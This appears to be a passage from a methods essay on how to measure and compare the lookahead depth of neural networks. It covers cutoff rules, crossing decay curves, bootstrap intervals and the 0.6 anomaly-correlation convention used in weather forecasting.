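Many studies only need to know which of two networks looks further ahead, and sometimes no choice of cutoff can reverse the answer. Suppose network A scores at least as high as network B at every horizon. At any cutoff, every horizon that passes for B also passes for A, so A's depth is at least as great as B's under both the last-success and the first-failure rule. The two depths may tie at some cutoffs.

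The cutoff has to be the same for both networks. A cutoff at half of each network's own score at h = 1 can favour the weaker one, even if its curve is lower throughout. For example, a network that scores 0.40, 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.28, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.13 would get a depth of 6, while the original gets 3. The same problem can occur if separate untrained copies give the two networks different reference levels, or if their significance tests use different numbers of positions.

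The order also stays the same under a change of scale, such as converting every accuracy to log-odds, but it may not under a change of measurement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in how researchers disable parts of a network often significantly changed the score of the same circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how often the circuit that performs worse on new examples gets the better score of the two. On one task, this happened for 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other inputs, and for 53.4% when they were zeros. If one network's patching curve is above another's with one kind of replacement, researchers should check that this holds with a different kind.

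### Two curves that cross

Now compare the invented network with a model B whose curve crosses its own:

| Horizon h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At a cutoff of 70%, the original network has a depth of 2 and B has 1. At 50%, the original has 3 and B has 4. If the score has to exceed 0.15, the original has 7 and B has 6. Researchers using these three rules would disagree about which network looks further ahead, even if they had the same data and made no mistakes.

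The area is 2.66 for the original and 2.67 for B, a difference far too small to rank them. If the test had stopped at h = 4, the original would have led by 2.35 to 2.33. Adding up the leads in bits also puts the original ahead, by 12.2 to 12.0, because bits give more weight to its high score at h = 1. A single ranking can't show that the original predicts the nearest and most distant moves better, while B is better at predicting the ones in between.

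Crossings like this are common in other fields. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) compares algorithms that learn to play Atari games. It plots the share of an algorithm's runs that score above each possible level. With many games, one algorithm's curve is rarely above another's at every level. IQN, for instance, seems better than Rainbow at levels of at least twice the human benchmark and worse below that. The algorithms' ranking also changed with the summary used, such as the median or the mean of the middle half of the scores.

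### Plotting depth against the cutoff

A researcher can make the same kind of plot for lookahead, with the cutoff on the horizontal axis and the depth on the vertical one. These are the ranges in which the two invented networks differ:

| Cutoff above | Up to | Original network | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.72 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.56 | 0.58 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.42 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 |
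| 0.32 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 7 | 6 |

The networks tie at all other cutoffs. A reader who prefers a different cutoff can look up the depth it gives without repeating the experiment, and can see that the two networks' depths never differ by more than one step.

The plot should also show sampling error, which the researcher can estimate with a bootstrap:

1. Draw games or texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original.
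2. Keep all the positions and horizons from each game or text drawn, and compute both networks' decay curves again.
3. Find both depths, and the difference between them, at every cutoff.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results at each cutoff.

The researcher should resample whole games or texts, because positions from the same one are not independent. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same principle in tests of language models, drawing from 30 scenarios with replacement in each round and then averaging the repeated scores for each scenario drawn. If the reference level comes from an untrained network, the researcher should recompute it in every round too.

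Intervals for depths are uneven because a depth jumps from one whole number to another. Suppose the invented study has 200 independent positions and the score has to exceed 0.15. The score of 0.14 at h = 8 would pass by chance in roughly three out of ten rounds, and the last-success rule would give a depth of 8 in each of those rounds. Reporting how often each depth occurs is therefore more informative than giving only the ends of the interval.

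These bands cover each cutoff separately. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) explains that part of a true curve can be expected to fall outside such a band. To say that one network is ahead at every cutoff, a researcher needs wider bands that cover both whole curves at once. For two independent samples and 95% confidence overall, each band needs a confidence level of √0.95, or about 97.5%.

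### Matching the rule to the claim

Nobody has to treat all cutoffs as equally good. Once a researcher decides what she wants to claim, many of them stop making sense:

| Claim | Measurement | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the later item | Probe | A lead over the raw input or an untrained network that luck can't explain |
| The network uses that information | Patching | A minimum effect on the output |
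| A person can rely on the prediction | Probe on typical positions | A fixed accuracy, such as 90% |

On this view, the invented network's depths of 7 and 1 are consistent, because its activations contain some information about the seventh half-move but a probe reaches 90% accuracy only for the first. Whether to measure depth by the last success or the first failure can also depend on the claim being made. Evidence of any information at h = 7 is enough to claim that the network represents something about that move, but claiming that it follows the whole line requires success at every step.

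*Unlocking the Future* (2024) tested two of these claims on the same language model, Llama-2-7b-chat. It used a probe to look for future actions in the activations, then blocked attention to information from earlier decisions and checked whether later decisions suffered. The results indicated that the model uses information from earlier steps, but that the later steps tended to matter most. The probe alone could not have supported either finding. The study calls the model's look-ahead ability "relatively preliminary".

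One objection is that studies would no longer be comparable. If one laboratory reports where information exists and another reports where a network uses it, readers can learn little about the networks from a table of their depths. Buizza and Leutbecher describe a similar problem in meteorology, where differences in the quantities, averages and scores used had made it harder to compare how far ahead different weather patterns can be predicted. Researchers could also wait until they had seen the curve and then choose whichever claim gives an impressive number.

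Both sides seem right to me only in part, or rather, each is right about a different use of the number. 

In a study of one network, researchers can choose the threshold rule to suit their claim, but comparing results between laboratories requires a shared rule, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Publishing the whole decay curve allows both, provided the laboratories used the same score and similar positions.

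### How weather forecasters chose 0.6

Weather forecasts also get worse gradually, and meteorologists have long used a conventional threshold on the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) to say how far ahead forecasts are useful. To compute the ACC, they subtract the average climate from both the forecast and the observed weather, then correlate what remains. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a worthless one about 0.

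According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the predicted positions of large weather systems are no longer useful when the score falls below 0.6. Its main single forecast typically reaches this level around day 8 or 9, and the average of its ensemble (many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) around day 10. The Global Climate and Weather Modeling Branch in the United States also describes scores above 0.6 as useful to forecasters, and it has published decay curves along with this threshold.

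The level comes from experience. An earlier guide from ECMWF (2015) says that forecasters found 0.6 "empirically" to mark the limit of skill for the largest weather patterns. A score of 0.5 has a mathematical meaning instead. If forecast and observed departures from the climate have the same typical size A, then

mean squared error = 2A² × (1 − ACC)

At 0.5 the error equals A², the error from predicting the average climate. So 0.5 serves as a reference level, and 0.6 is a judgement about how far above it a forecast must be to be usable.

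Despite this convention, meteorologists use other cutoffs for other purposes. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks the day the score falls below 0.8, and *ECMWF's forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) compares forecasting centres by the day it reaches 0.85. The 0.8 measure showed no clear recent improvement, although the average error of six-day forecasts was the lowest yet.

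Buizza and Leutbecher used a rule much closer to a significance test. They measured how long an ensemble's predicted probabilities remain significantly better, at the 99% level, than a forecast based on the range of weather normal for the season. For conditions at a single place and time, this was 16 to 23 days, roughly twice as long as the 0.6 convention gives. The two results also differ in score and type of forecast, so the cutoff alone doesn't account for the gap.

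Interpretability researchers would find it harder to agree on a level, because nobody relies on a probe's chess predictions the way forecasters rely on weather maps. They could more easily agree on the test positions, the reference network and the score. Chess comes closest to such a standard, since Cruz reused many of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, and Sandmann and colleagues used similar filters to choose theirs.
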